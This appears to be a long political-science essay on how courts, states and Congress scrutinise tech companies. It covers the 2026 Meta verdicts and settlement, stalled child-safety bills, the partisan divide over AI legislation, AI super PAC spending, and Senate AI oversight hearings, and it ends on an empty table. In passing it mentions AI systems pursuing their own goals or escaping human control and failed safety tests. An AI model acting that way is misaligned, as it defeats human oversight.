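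The first verdicts came on consecutive days in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that half of the $6 million was punitive damages and that the jury blamed both Meta and Google's YouTube for her depression and anxiety. In August, the judge in New Mexico added $567 million and ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, about three hours a day (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). PBS notes that the order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and that Meta said it would appeal.

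The larger federal trial began in California on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement with 47 states. Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). The settlement includes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on night-time use, and an independent auditor who can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day for the 29 states in the federal case.

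*Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (Georgia Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. New Mexico had already won its own judgment. Attorneys general who signed the same agreement described it in ways that suited their politics. Keith Ellison of Minnesota, a Democrat, spoke of protecting children from exploitation by massive corporations, while Chris Carr of Georgia, a Republican, credited Meta with being the first company to come to the table.

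The payments will not hurt Meta much. They total at most $17.1 billion, or $1.71 billion a year, which is about three days of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The changes to Instagram may cost it more, since advertisers pay for the time users spend there. The verdicts and the settlement do not resolve the scientific dispute over how much teenage depression social media causes.

Settlements can also limit what the public learns. Zuckerberg was listed as an expected witness in California, but the agreement ended the trial before he testified. When Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with two teenagers that autumn, the terms were confidential. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, Bansal (2026) reports that Sarah Gardner, a child-safety campaigner and critic of Snap, thinks the company feared what its internal documents would reveal. But a company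 may also settle to avoid the cost of a trial or an unpredictable jury.

Still, scrutiny of social media companies got much further than scrutiny of ExxonMobil, which Democrats pursued almost alone. Republicans helped to lead the investigation into Meta, which took five years to reach a settlement with money and enforceable rules. The comparison isn't exact, because a jury can picture harm to children more easily than harm from a misleading advertisement about the climate.

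### Why agreement has not produced a federal law

Child safety should have been easy for Congress to agree on. On a second imaginary scale, 0 means that platforms have no duties towards children and 10 means very strict ones. Current law is at 2, Republicans want 6 and Democrats want 8. Both parties would then prefer anything between 2 and 10 to the current law, so they only have to agree on how strict to be.

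The House and Senate have not passed the same bill on children's online safety. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117. That was 11 votes more than it needed under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting.

Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) explains the main difference between the two bills. The Senate bill, which Blackburn sponsored again and 76 senators co-sponsored, would impose a "duty of care" to prevent harms such as eating disorders, compulsive use and depression. The House bill would require only "reasonable" policies against a shorter list that includes violent threats, sexual exploitation and drugs. The dispute divided the two chambers more than the parties. A Republican and a Democrat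 negotiated the House compromise, and Blackburn joined two Democratic senators in opposing it.

The companies tried to take advantage of this. *Meta lobbies Congress for immunity from lawsuits alleging online harm to children* (Mion, 2026) covers a report that Meta wanted the Senate bill to protect it from such lawsuits. Senator Maria Cantwell warned that the House bill could let companies get cases thrown out of court. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the House bill, disagreed. In Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), he describes it as a minimum that states could exceed, including by imposing their own duty of care.

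The parties' old disagreement about speech also resurfaced. A platform with a legal duty to prevent depression might remove lawful posts to be safe, so each party could worry about losing posts it values. In 2024 the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, raised concerns about free speech, while some LGBTQ groups feared that conservative officials would use the law against material for gay and transgender teenagers.

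These failures weaken the claim that opposite grievances alone saved Section 230. Congress also struggled to act where the parties largely agreed, so lobbying, constitutional doubts and rivalry between the chambers probably contributed to both outcomes. Congress has passed narrower laws against material that hardly anyone defended. In 2018 it removed Section 230's protection against some sex-trafficking claims, and in 2025 it required platforms to take down intimate images shared without consent.

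Agreement between the parties made the most difference in the states. An attorney general can sue without the 60 Senate votes usually needed to pass a federal law, but one who sues alone faces a company with far more lawyers. A coalition of both parties could share the work and was much harder for Meta to dismiss as a political attack. Some attorneys general have since turned their attention to AI chatbots as well.

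### Investigations of misinformation researchers

From 2023, House Republicans investigated some of the academics who studied the platforms. One target was the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that had helped run the Election Integrity Partnership. The partnership tracked false claims about voting during the 2020 election and reported some posts to the companies. By its own count, the companies labelled, removed or restricted about 35 percent of the links it reported.

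Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Stanford in April 2023. In a report that November, his committee argued that federal officials had used universities to censor Americans' political opinions, which the Constitution forbade the government from doing itself. The researchers answered that they had given the companies information and the companies had made every decision. The 35 percent figure fits their account, since the companies left most of the links alone, but it also means the reports had some effect.

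By mid-2024 Stanford's observatory had lost its founder and most of its staff, and had stopped studying elections. The university's legal costs reportedly ran to millions of dollars. Stanford denied that it was closing the observatory because of outside pressure, and said the observatory's work on child safety would continue.

That work shows what can be at risk when a research group becomes a partisan target. In 2023 the observatory documented networks selling child sexual abuse material on Instagram. It also found more than 1,000 confirmed images of such abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train AI image generators. Republicans who objected to its election work did not object to these findings, but the same organisation had produced both. Groups that test AI models for several kinds of failure could face the same risk if testing for one kind became a partisan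 issue.

Republicans also took their complaint to court. In 2022 Missouri's attorney general, Eric Schmitt, sued to stop federal officials from pressing platforms to remove posts. Louisiana joined the suit, which became *Murthy v. Missouri*, and several social media users joined later. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the challengers lacked standing because they had not shown that the officials' actions had injured them in a way a court could remedy. The majority did not decide whether the pressure was legal, but the three dissenters thought officials had probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

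Two months later, Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed Facebook to remove posts about COVID-19, including humour, and that he regretted not objecting more openly. The Biden administration said it had encouraged responsible action to protect public health. The letter is the best evidence that the Republican inquiries were a form of accountability, because government pressure on speech is a proper subject for Congress. But the letter concerned officials and a company, and Jordan could have investigated both without demanding years of emails from academics, who had much less power over what people could post.

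Researchers and Democrats call the inquiries intimidation, and the results partly support them. Anchorage Daily News' *Trump is complicating the GOP's anti-censorship campaign* reports that some university researchers have stopped tracking disinformation and reduced their contact with technology companies. The article concludes that the Republican campaign against content moderation largely worked, because platforms also weakened or reversed some of their rules against misinformation and hate speech. Republicans could reply that accountability for censorship should have these results. But fewer outsiders now have the time and money to measure what happened after the rules changed.

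The parties' positions on government pressure then began to change with the party that held the presidency. In September 2025, ABC suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel after Brendan Carr, the Trump-appointed chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, criticised him and hinted at action against broadcasters. Carr denied making a threat. At a Senate hearing the next month, senators from both parties condemned "jawboning", the practice of pressing private companies to suppress speech. But Schmitt, who was now a senator and led the hearing, spoke of a "vast censorship regime" under Biden and said he had seen no evidence of illegal pressure under Trump. Rosen, who in 2020 had asked the platforms about disinformation and hatred they left up, now accused Trump of censorship.

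Cruz was an exception. He had called Carr's threat "dangerous", and he planned to use the hearing to promote a bill that would let Americans sue the government over jawboning, whichever party held the presidency. He missed the hearing because of a family matter, and most of the senators who attended repeated their parties' arguments.

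## How AI legislation moved from shared support to party dispute

When Congress questioned social media executives in 2020, each party already had its own complaint about them. State legislators began writing AI laws before either party had settled on a view of AI, and Democrats and Republicans passed some of the first laws together. By September 2026, party leaders in Washington disagreed over whether to pass any binding rules for the most powerful models.

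Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied the early years of AI legislation to find out what makes a new issue partisan. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices in 44 states replied (about 2 percent). For four case studies, they also read the testimony, speeches and votes on AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022, one in Idaho, one in Illinois and two in Colorado.

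They describe four triggers that can divide legislators by party: rival definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tool, who takes part in the debate, and the policy area people link the issue to. The table gives some of the survey's results.

| Legislators' view | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a law on privacy | 70% | 61% |
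| Prefer formal government regulation to looser oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Legislators in both parties worried about AI in general, and 65 percent of all those surveyed thought it was better to start regulating than to wait. The parties split over formal regulation, policing and defence, which they had disagreed about long before AI.

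The close results are uncertain because only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part. With so few respondents, a gap of up to about 18 points could arise by chance, and the survey could easily have missed a real difference of 10 points. Those who answered a survey about AI may also be more interested in AI than most legislators.

### Four laws in three states

Idaho's 2019 law on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial shows how much support for a bill can depend on how its sponsors define the problem. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and wanted proof that each tool was free of bias. Opponents replied that this bias did not exist or was only theoretical. The Republican sponsor then put more weight on a different complaint, that nobody could see inside the "black box". The legislature dropped the bias requirement but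 let the public inspect all documents about the software, including trade secrets, and the bill passed unanimously.

This compromise helped scrutiny by giving outsiders a way to find faults in the software, but weakened it by no longer requiring anyone to show that the software was unbiased. In Colorado two years later, supporters of a bill on insurers' use of AI kept racial discrimination at the centre of their case, and the vote followed party lines.

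Illinois is the clearest example of the second trigger, the choice of policy tool. In 2019 its legislators, with support from both parties, required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews. In 2021 an amendment required companies that relied only on AI to decide whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment carried no penalty, and one Republican supporter called it "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans voted against it as a burden on business.

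Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on mild rules was partly a "pseudo-consensus". A Republican might vote for a notice requirement because it implies approval of AI use and may prevent stricter rules, while a Democrat might vote for it as a first step towards stricter rules. The parties' opposite aims may have helped to pass a law in Illinois, unlike in the dispute over social media, because the law was weak enough to suit both. One Democrat warned at the time that notice alone might give employers cover to use biased software.

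The third trigger is who testifies. At the hearings on Colorado's insurance bill, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for large changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The following year, Colorado considered a bill to limit facial recognition in schools and police forces. Six academics supported it, and the only two opposing witnesses were from the security industry's trade association and Clearview AI, a young company that sells facial recognition. More Republicans voted for this bill than for the insurance bill, including some who had loudly opposed the earlier one.

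The survey suggests why academics might have made a difference. Republican legislators ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups to listen to about AI. But on ethical and social questions, legislators in both parties ranked academics second on average.

Businesses can also lead Republicans to support regulation. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group of bail insurers, helped draft Idaho's law. Its members lose business if judges use software to release more people without bail, so they wanted the software's workings disclosed. Like Henry McComb in the Crédit Mobilier scandal, they had a private motive for revealing information that others could then check.

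The last trigger is a bill's policy area. Jacobson and colleagues call choosing the area where a bill will meet the least resistance "subsystem shopping". Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, so legislators did not treat it only as a dispute about crime. In Idaho, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, told legislators about a lawsuit over an algorithm the state had used in Medicaid decisions. The example helped turn a criminal justice bill into one about how the government uses computers, and some earlier opponents became interested.

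The two Colorado bills, however, differed in several ways, including their witnesses, their subject and whether they mainly affected companies or public bodies, so comparing them can't show which difference won the Republican votes. The study also covers only laws that passed, which leaves out bills that party conflict killed. Those laws applied more to insurers, employers and public bodies that used AI than to the companies that built it. Frontier AI companies had far less at stake in these debates than they do in a federal law on their newest models.

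### Local officials, state committees and foreign parliaments

Republican and Democratic local officials in the US were closer on AI regulation a few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than they had been before it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, so the gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16.

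This seems to conflict with Jacobson and colleagues' view that chances for agreement became rarer after 2022, but the local officials were agreeing with a general statement, and the state cases suggest that general statements are the easiest to agree on. Hatz and colleagues also found that officials in the two parties held similar views on most of AI's likely effects, but Democrats gave more support to a wide range of specific policies. Only 30 percent of all officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, so many of these opinions may have been open to change.

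State legislators and their advisers had also given little thought to the failures that worry frontier AI researchers most. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks listed in all 18 reports published by state committees on AI with a catalogue drawn from 65 research documents. None of the state reports discussed AI systems that pursue their own goals or come into conflict with human goals, a risk that 48 percent of the research documents covered. The state reports also rarely mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. The gap was much smaller for discrimination, which 61 percent of the state reports and 70 percent of the research documents covered.

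The comparison somewhat exaggerates the committees' neglect, because the researchers chose documents meant to classify risks, whereas many committees wanted to know how their states could benefit from AI. Most of the reports also date from 2023 to 2025, before the incidents of summer 2026. Still, the reports suggest that the parties had not agreed on what to do about an AI system that escapes human control. Few legislators had discussed the subject at all, so it was not associated with either party, but there was also no bill ready to introduce.

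Parties in other countries have also started to divide over AI, at least when they discuss jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on 1.5 million speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The researchers searched for words related to AI and automation, then used a Google model to identify 5,317 speeches about AI and work and classify what each speaker said. The model's judgments of whether a speech was relevant matched a human coder's in 97.8 percent of a test sample.

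Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2 percent promoted or invested in AI, 21.8 percent regulated or restricted it, 20.6 percent provided training, and 2.3 percent compensated people who lost out. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunities in 80 to 86 percent of theirs and threats in about a third. Social democrats mentioned both about equally.

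The radical right's enthusiasm is surprising because earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. A party's supporters may therefore fear a technology that its politicians promote, as many Republican voters do in the United States.

Governing parties were also more favourable to AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for ideology, country and year. This fits the history of congressional oversight, but being in government does not fully explain how parties treat AI, because President Biden ordered federal oversight of AI in 2023, when his own party held the White House. The study covers only speeches about work, and a politician who praises AI's effect on productivity could still demand an investigation of a company that hid an accident.

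### The fight over state laws

In 2025 the main federal dispute was about who should regulate AI. House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. The Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voting to keep it.

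Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate campaign for the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Blackburn wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on AI imitations of musicians' voices, an important issue in her state of Tennessee. Seventeen Republican governors had also asked Congress to drop the ban. Many Republicans clearly disliked this version of preemption, but some who voted against it would have accepted another.

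President Trump returned to preemption in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal funding. The order also called for a draft preemption law for Congress, with exceptions that included child safety. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and New York's governor signed a law on frontier AI later that month.

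Two of the triggers help explain why Republicans divided. Supporters of preemption defined the problem as a confusing set of state laws that could slow American companies in a race with China. Blackburn and the governors connected AI to children, musicians and the rights of states, which many Republicans already wanted to protect. Democrats could join them without sharing their reasons, because both groups could vote down a federal ban on state laws without agreeing on what the states should do.

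### AI companies' money in the 2026 elections

Jacobson and colleagues think bipartisan laws passed partly because AI developers' early lobbying was poorly organized. By 2026 the industry was spending heavily on elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

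The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were among the largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

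Each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so neither backed only one party. Having friends in both parties protected a company best in the earlier calculation about friendly and hostile outlets. But the networks wanted different laws, so a legislator who offended one could hope for money from the other.

Their biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, where Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier AI, was a candidate. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which is 42 percent of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

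The networks became more cautious after that. They spent most of their money before November (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

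Tallies of wins and losses can mislead, because a super PAC can build an impressive record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, therefore looked at competitive races and found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve that were called. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But this is stronger evidence about cryptocurrency groups than about AI groups, because White's later article *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) attributes about $170 million of the $250 million to the cryptocurrency groups.

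The losses were not necessarily a vote for AI regulation either. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races, including those supported by the side that wanted stronger rules. Their defeats may have had little to do with who paid for the advertisements. Local votes on the same day provide clearer evidence, as voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity use without having an opinion about model safety.

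In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money could still affect legislation, because a state legislator who saw what Bores faced as a candidate may hesitate to sponsor a similar law. Leading the Future also had just over $20 million left after the election.

### The stand-off of September 2026

In early September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their proposal would also pause the development of advanced AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. Days later, AI company leaders also asked for a slower pace. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Amodei published an essay called *We must pace the frontier* and that leaders at OpenAI,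 Google and Elon Musk's AI company made similar calls.

Trump rejected the push for AI regulation. On 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for warning of dangers that he said would not happen, and the next day he called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy". He also said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, rejected an emergency moratorium. He said he would call the House back to vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rules that Congress did not yet understand and suggested a summit with the companies.

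David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that companies worried about the pace could slow down by themselves. Some of Trump's other allies suspected that the largest companies wanted rules that would hold back smaller competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, since a company's request for regulation can serve its own interests. But Sacks's answer does not address competition, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that does not.

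Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. House Democrats met on 15 September to discuss it. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan special committee with subpoena power, while Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews. Both ideas were much milder than the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed.

John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a narrower bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. But companies that agreed on the need for a slower pace disagreed about legislation. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that those talks would let the industry police itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*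 (Gold and Wu, 2026).

At the summit on 29 September, Trump and the executives signed a voluntary commitment stating that each company was responsible for developing its technology safely, and that it might make sense to write some of the steps into law later. That same day, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, asked the Senate to pass a stricter bill without a vote. It would have created a safety board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

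Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill by objecting to Warner's request, which needed every senator's consent. He argued that the bill gave the board too much power and said any federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill did not yet have a number, so Cruz's complaint about haste had some basis. Because one objection was enough, the episode does not show how many Republicans would have voted against the bill.

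The dispute followed the pattern that Jacobson and colleagues had found in the states. Nearly everyone could accept general statements about safety, but they divided over enforceable standards and a new federal body, as Illinois legislators had divided over a much smaller reporting duty. The White House document gave the companies and the president a form of agreement that required little of either.

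AI legislation also faced obstacles besides party rivalry. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) quotes Republican senator Rick Scott, who doubted that a Congress unable to pass a budget could deal with AI.

### Between the parties or within them?

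Several prominent Republicans broke with Trump that month. Senator Josh Hawley was already investigating OpenAI, and on the day of the summit he argued in the *Washington Post* for mandatory tests before release. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was due to speak at the same AI conference as Sanders. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had persuaded him that development must slow down. Rogers was running in a swing state and needed votes from outside Trump's base, but he still took a position the president had just mocked.

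Hawley chose a favourable policy area by basing his case on national security. Republicans who dislike new regulators often accept strong government powers in defence, so they might support a test for dangerous models that they would reject as consumer protection.

The table shows how opinion divided on the three main questions.

| Question | Republicans | Democrats and allies |
|---|---|---|
| Should federal law require companies to test models? | Trump and Johnson would not commit to a law. Thune worked on a narrow bill, and Hawley wanted mandatory tests. | Klobuchar worked with Thune. Warner wanted stricter, enforceable standards. |
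| Should advanced development slow down or stop? | Trump opposed limits. Rogers wanted to slow down. | Sanders and Casar wanted a pause and a ban. Others preferred reviews or a new committee. |
| Should the federal government override state AI laws? | Trump and Cruz wanted it to. Seventeen governors opposed the 2025 ban. | Every Democratic senator voted to remove the 2025 ban. |

In September 2026, the main division over whether to pass binding AI rules soon was between the parties' leaders, but disagreement over what those rules should contain was largely within the parties. Neither party had a common position on how fast AI should develop, and preemption divided Republicans more than Democrats. The partisan split over AI is less complete than the one over ExxonMobil.

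Trump's position makes Republican politicians look more united than they are, because those who agree with Hawley have little to gain from a bill that the president may veto. But Trump did not create all the differences between the parties, since state legislators disagreed over formal regulation in the 2021–22 survey, when he was out of office and few people had heard of OpenAI. If he changed his mind, a testing law would become much more likely, but the parties would probably still argue about how strict it should be and who should enforce it.

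After their victory in November, Democrats will control which bills reach a vote from January 2027, but they will not have the 60 Senate votes they normally need to pass them or enough votes to override a veto. Before the election, Basu judged that major federal rules were unlikely before early 2029, whichever party won. A deal might be possible if Democrats accepted preemption in return for mandatory tests. The resulting law would be bipartisan, but it could weaken scrutiny if the tests were easy to pass and states could no longer enforce stricter rules.

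## When Congress investigates AI companies, and what it learns

Democrats may not be able to pass a major AI law after they take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027, but a committee doesn't need the president's signature to investigate a company. Most committees can hold hearings, issue subpoenas, interview witnesses in private, hold people in contempt and refer matters to the executive branch, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). The firm considers publicity the tool that committees use most often and most effectively.

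Congress adds most to scrutiny when it obtains facts that a company would otherwise have kept private. Publicity alone can hurt a company without revealing anything new.

### Investigations under divided and unified government

Congress investigates the president's administration more when the opposing party controls the House. Using data from 1898 to 2014, Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler found 44 more days of investigations when different parties controlled the House and the presidency than when one party controlled both, according to LegBranch's *Who polices the administrative state?* The article doesn't say whether the figure is for a year or a two-year Congress, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. David Parker and Matthew Dull, who studied 1947 to 2004, also linked investigations to conflict between Congress and the president.

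Congress seems to investigate more under divided government partly because its members want to win votes. Kenneth Lowande, who wrote the LegBranch article, and Justin Peck found that the Senate did not investigate more under divided government when state legislatures chose senators. It began to do so once senators had to campaign for votes, as House members did.

*How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023) compares two Congresses in which Democrats controlled the House. In 2019 and 2020, with Trump as president, House committees held 405 hearings to oversee the executive branch. In the next two years, under Joe Biden, they held 323. Committees also sent roughly three times as many oversight letters under Trump, partly because those that could not meet safely during the pandemic wrote letters instead.

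A party that controls both Congress and the presidency does not always stop investigating. MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, counted days of oversight hearings from 1947 to 2010. Each chamber averaged 292 a year. In the first two years after a chamber's majority party won back the presidency, the chamber held about 85 more hearing days a year than it did when unified government had lasted longer. This increase was statistically indistinguishable from the one under divided government, although the increase under divided government was larger when the researchers looked at individual committees or agencies.

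MacDonald and McGrath think these committees want to undo what agencies did under the previous president, and that new agency heads from the committees' own party are willing to help. Two of their results fit this explanation. The expected number of House hearing days was about 450 a year after the other party had held the presidency for four years, and over 625 after twelve. Between 1999 and 2011, committees in newly unified governments also held 9 percent more hearings with agencies that shared their politics than with other agencies. The researchers could not observe whether the agencies then changed their policies.

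Party conflict also seems to matter less in oversight that the public rarely sees. Lowande collected about 50,000 records of members of Congress contacting 16 agencies between 2007 and 2011. Members were no more likely to contact an agency whose politics were far from their own. They were more likely to contact an agency if they sat on the relevant committee or if a programme was performing badly. Lowande suspects that members behave less politically without an audience, but he calls this a hunch.

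### From agencies to companies

These studies are about the executive branch, and Reynolds and Maehr deliberately left out hearings and letters aimed at private companies. Embarrassing an AI company does not automatically embarrass the president, so the opposition party has less reason to do it.

Unified government may even be worse for companies, because a majority that doesn't want to investigate its own president still has staff and subpoena power, and still wants headlines. Akin Gump's *Congressional Investigations Outlook for the 119th Congress & the Trump Administration* (2024) predicted that Republicans, who were about to control the White House and both chambers, would mainly investigate targets outside the federal government. Bloomberg Law's *New Congress Expected to Zoom to Private Sector Investigations* agreed and also expected inquiries into the Biden years. Law firms such as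 Akin Gump sell help with investigations, so they have an incentive to predict many of them.

In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked technology companies including Google and OpenAI whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI. This early inquiry fitted both predictions, because the companies had the evidence but the target was a former Democratic president.

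Committees also have limited time. A former staff director told MacDonald and McGrath that each hour of hearings took perhaps 100 hours of staff work. Reynolds and Maehr cite research finding that divided government does not lead to more hearings when a committee has few staff. A committee busy investigating the president may therefore have little time for an AI company, unless investigating the company also helps it investigate the president.

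### What political hearings can uncover

Politicians who want headlines can still uncover useful facts. A committee staff member told MacDonald and McGrath about "cramming", in which phone companies billed customers, without their consent, for other firms' services. The companies at first denied knowing about it, but according to the staff member, the committee proved in a series of hearings that they were complicit. Three federal agencies investigated, companies paid hundreds of millions of dollars in fines, and the practice stopped. Members of the committee's majority also wanted a law against cramming but could not pass one.

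This account comes from someone who worked for the committee and may exaggerate its success. But it shows how hearings can have consequences without a new law if agencies cooperate. Agencies have less reason to cooperate when the president who appointed their leaders is not from the committee's majority party. Divided government could therefore produce more hearings about AI companies but less agency action in response, while newly unified government could produce many hearings and a lot of agency action.

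What a committee learns also depends on its witnesses. Political scientists including Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You have studied how party control affects whom committees call. Reynolds and Maehr explain that a majority with a president from its own party has a better chance of passing laws, so it has more use for agency officials who know how policies work. Federal agency officials were 43 percent of witnesses at House oversight hearings in 2019 and 2020, and 51 percent in the next two years. The share was lower under Trump partly because some of his officials refused to appear. If government AI testers refused to appear, a committee would have to rely more on the companies for information.

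### Six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024

Senators relied heavily on the industry when they first tried to learn about advanced AI, even though the subject was not yet very partisan. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings called "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Democrat Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Leach grouped statements from 15 hours of testimony into themes.

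The hearings had 21 witnesses. Eight of the 17 at the first five hearings worked for technology companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia. Leach gives the industry a larger share, ten of 16 participants, though that total conflicts with her own count of 21 witnesses. She seems to reach ten by including Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom she lists under both academia and industry. It is odd to count Bengio as representing the industry's interests, since he signed a 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their most powerful work for at least six months.

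Leach's main evidence is that senators repeated what companies told them. Company witnesses said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American leadership in AI would help protect American values. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped for tools that might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not do so. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's qualification.

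The witnesses' influence on senators is harder to see in another of Leach's examples. William Dally of Nvidia told the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Cory Booker had used almost the same words at the first hearing, so he can't have got them from Dally's testimony. Many people in 2023 thought AI was unstoppable, and senators could have picked up the idea elsewhere. Leach is openly critical of the industry, and she chose representative quotations but did not count how often senators challenged the witnesses.

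Nearly all the senators she quotes accepting the industry's ideas are Democrats, so Republicans were not the only ones who deferred to AI companies. The hearings were also weak scrutiny because executives could describe what AI might do in ten years without mentioning any safety tests that had recently failed. The sixth hearing, on insiders' perspectives, was better suited to finding failures. Its witnesses included Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher.

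### Inquiries into the failures of 2025 and 2026

Later failures gave members of Congress something specific to ask about. The table lists the main inquiries and demands, with D for Democrat and R for Republican.

| Date | Who acted | Power used | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
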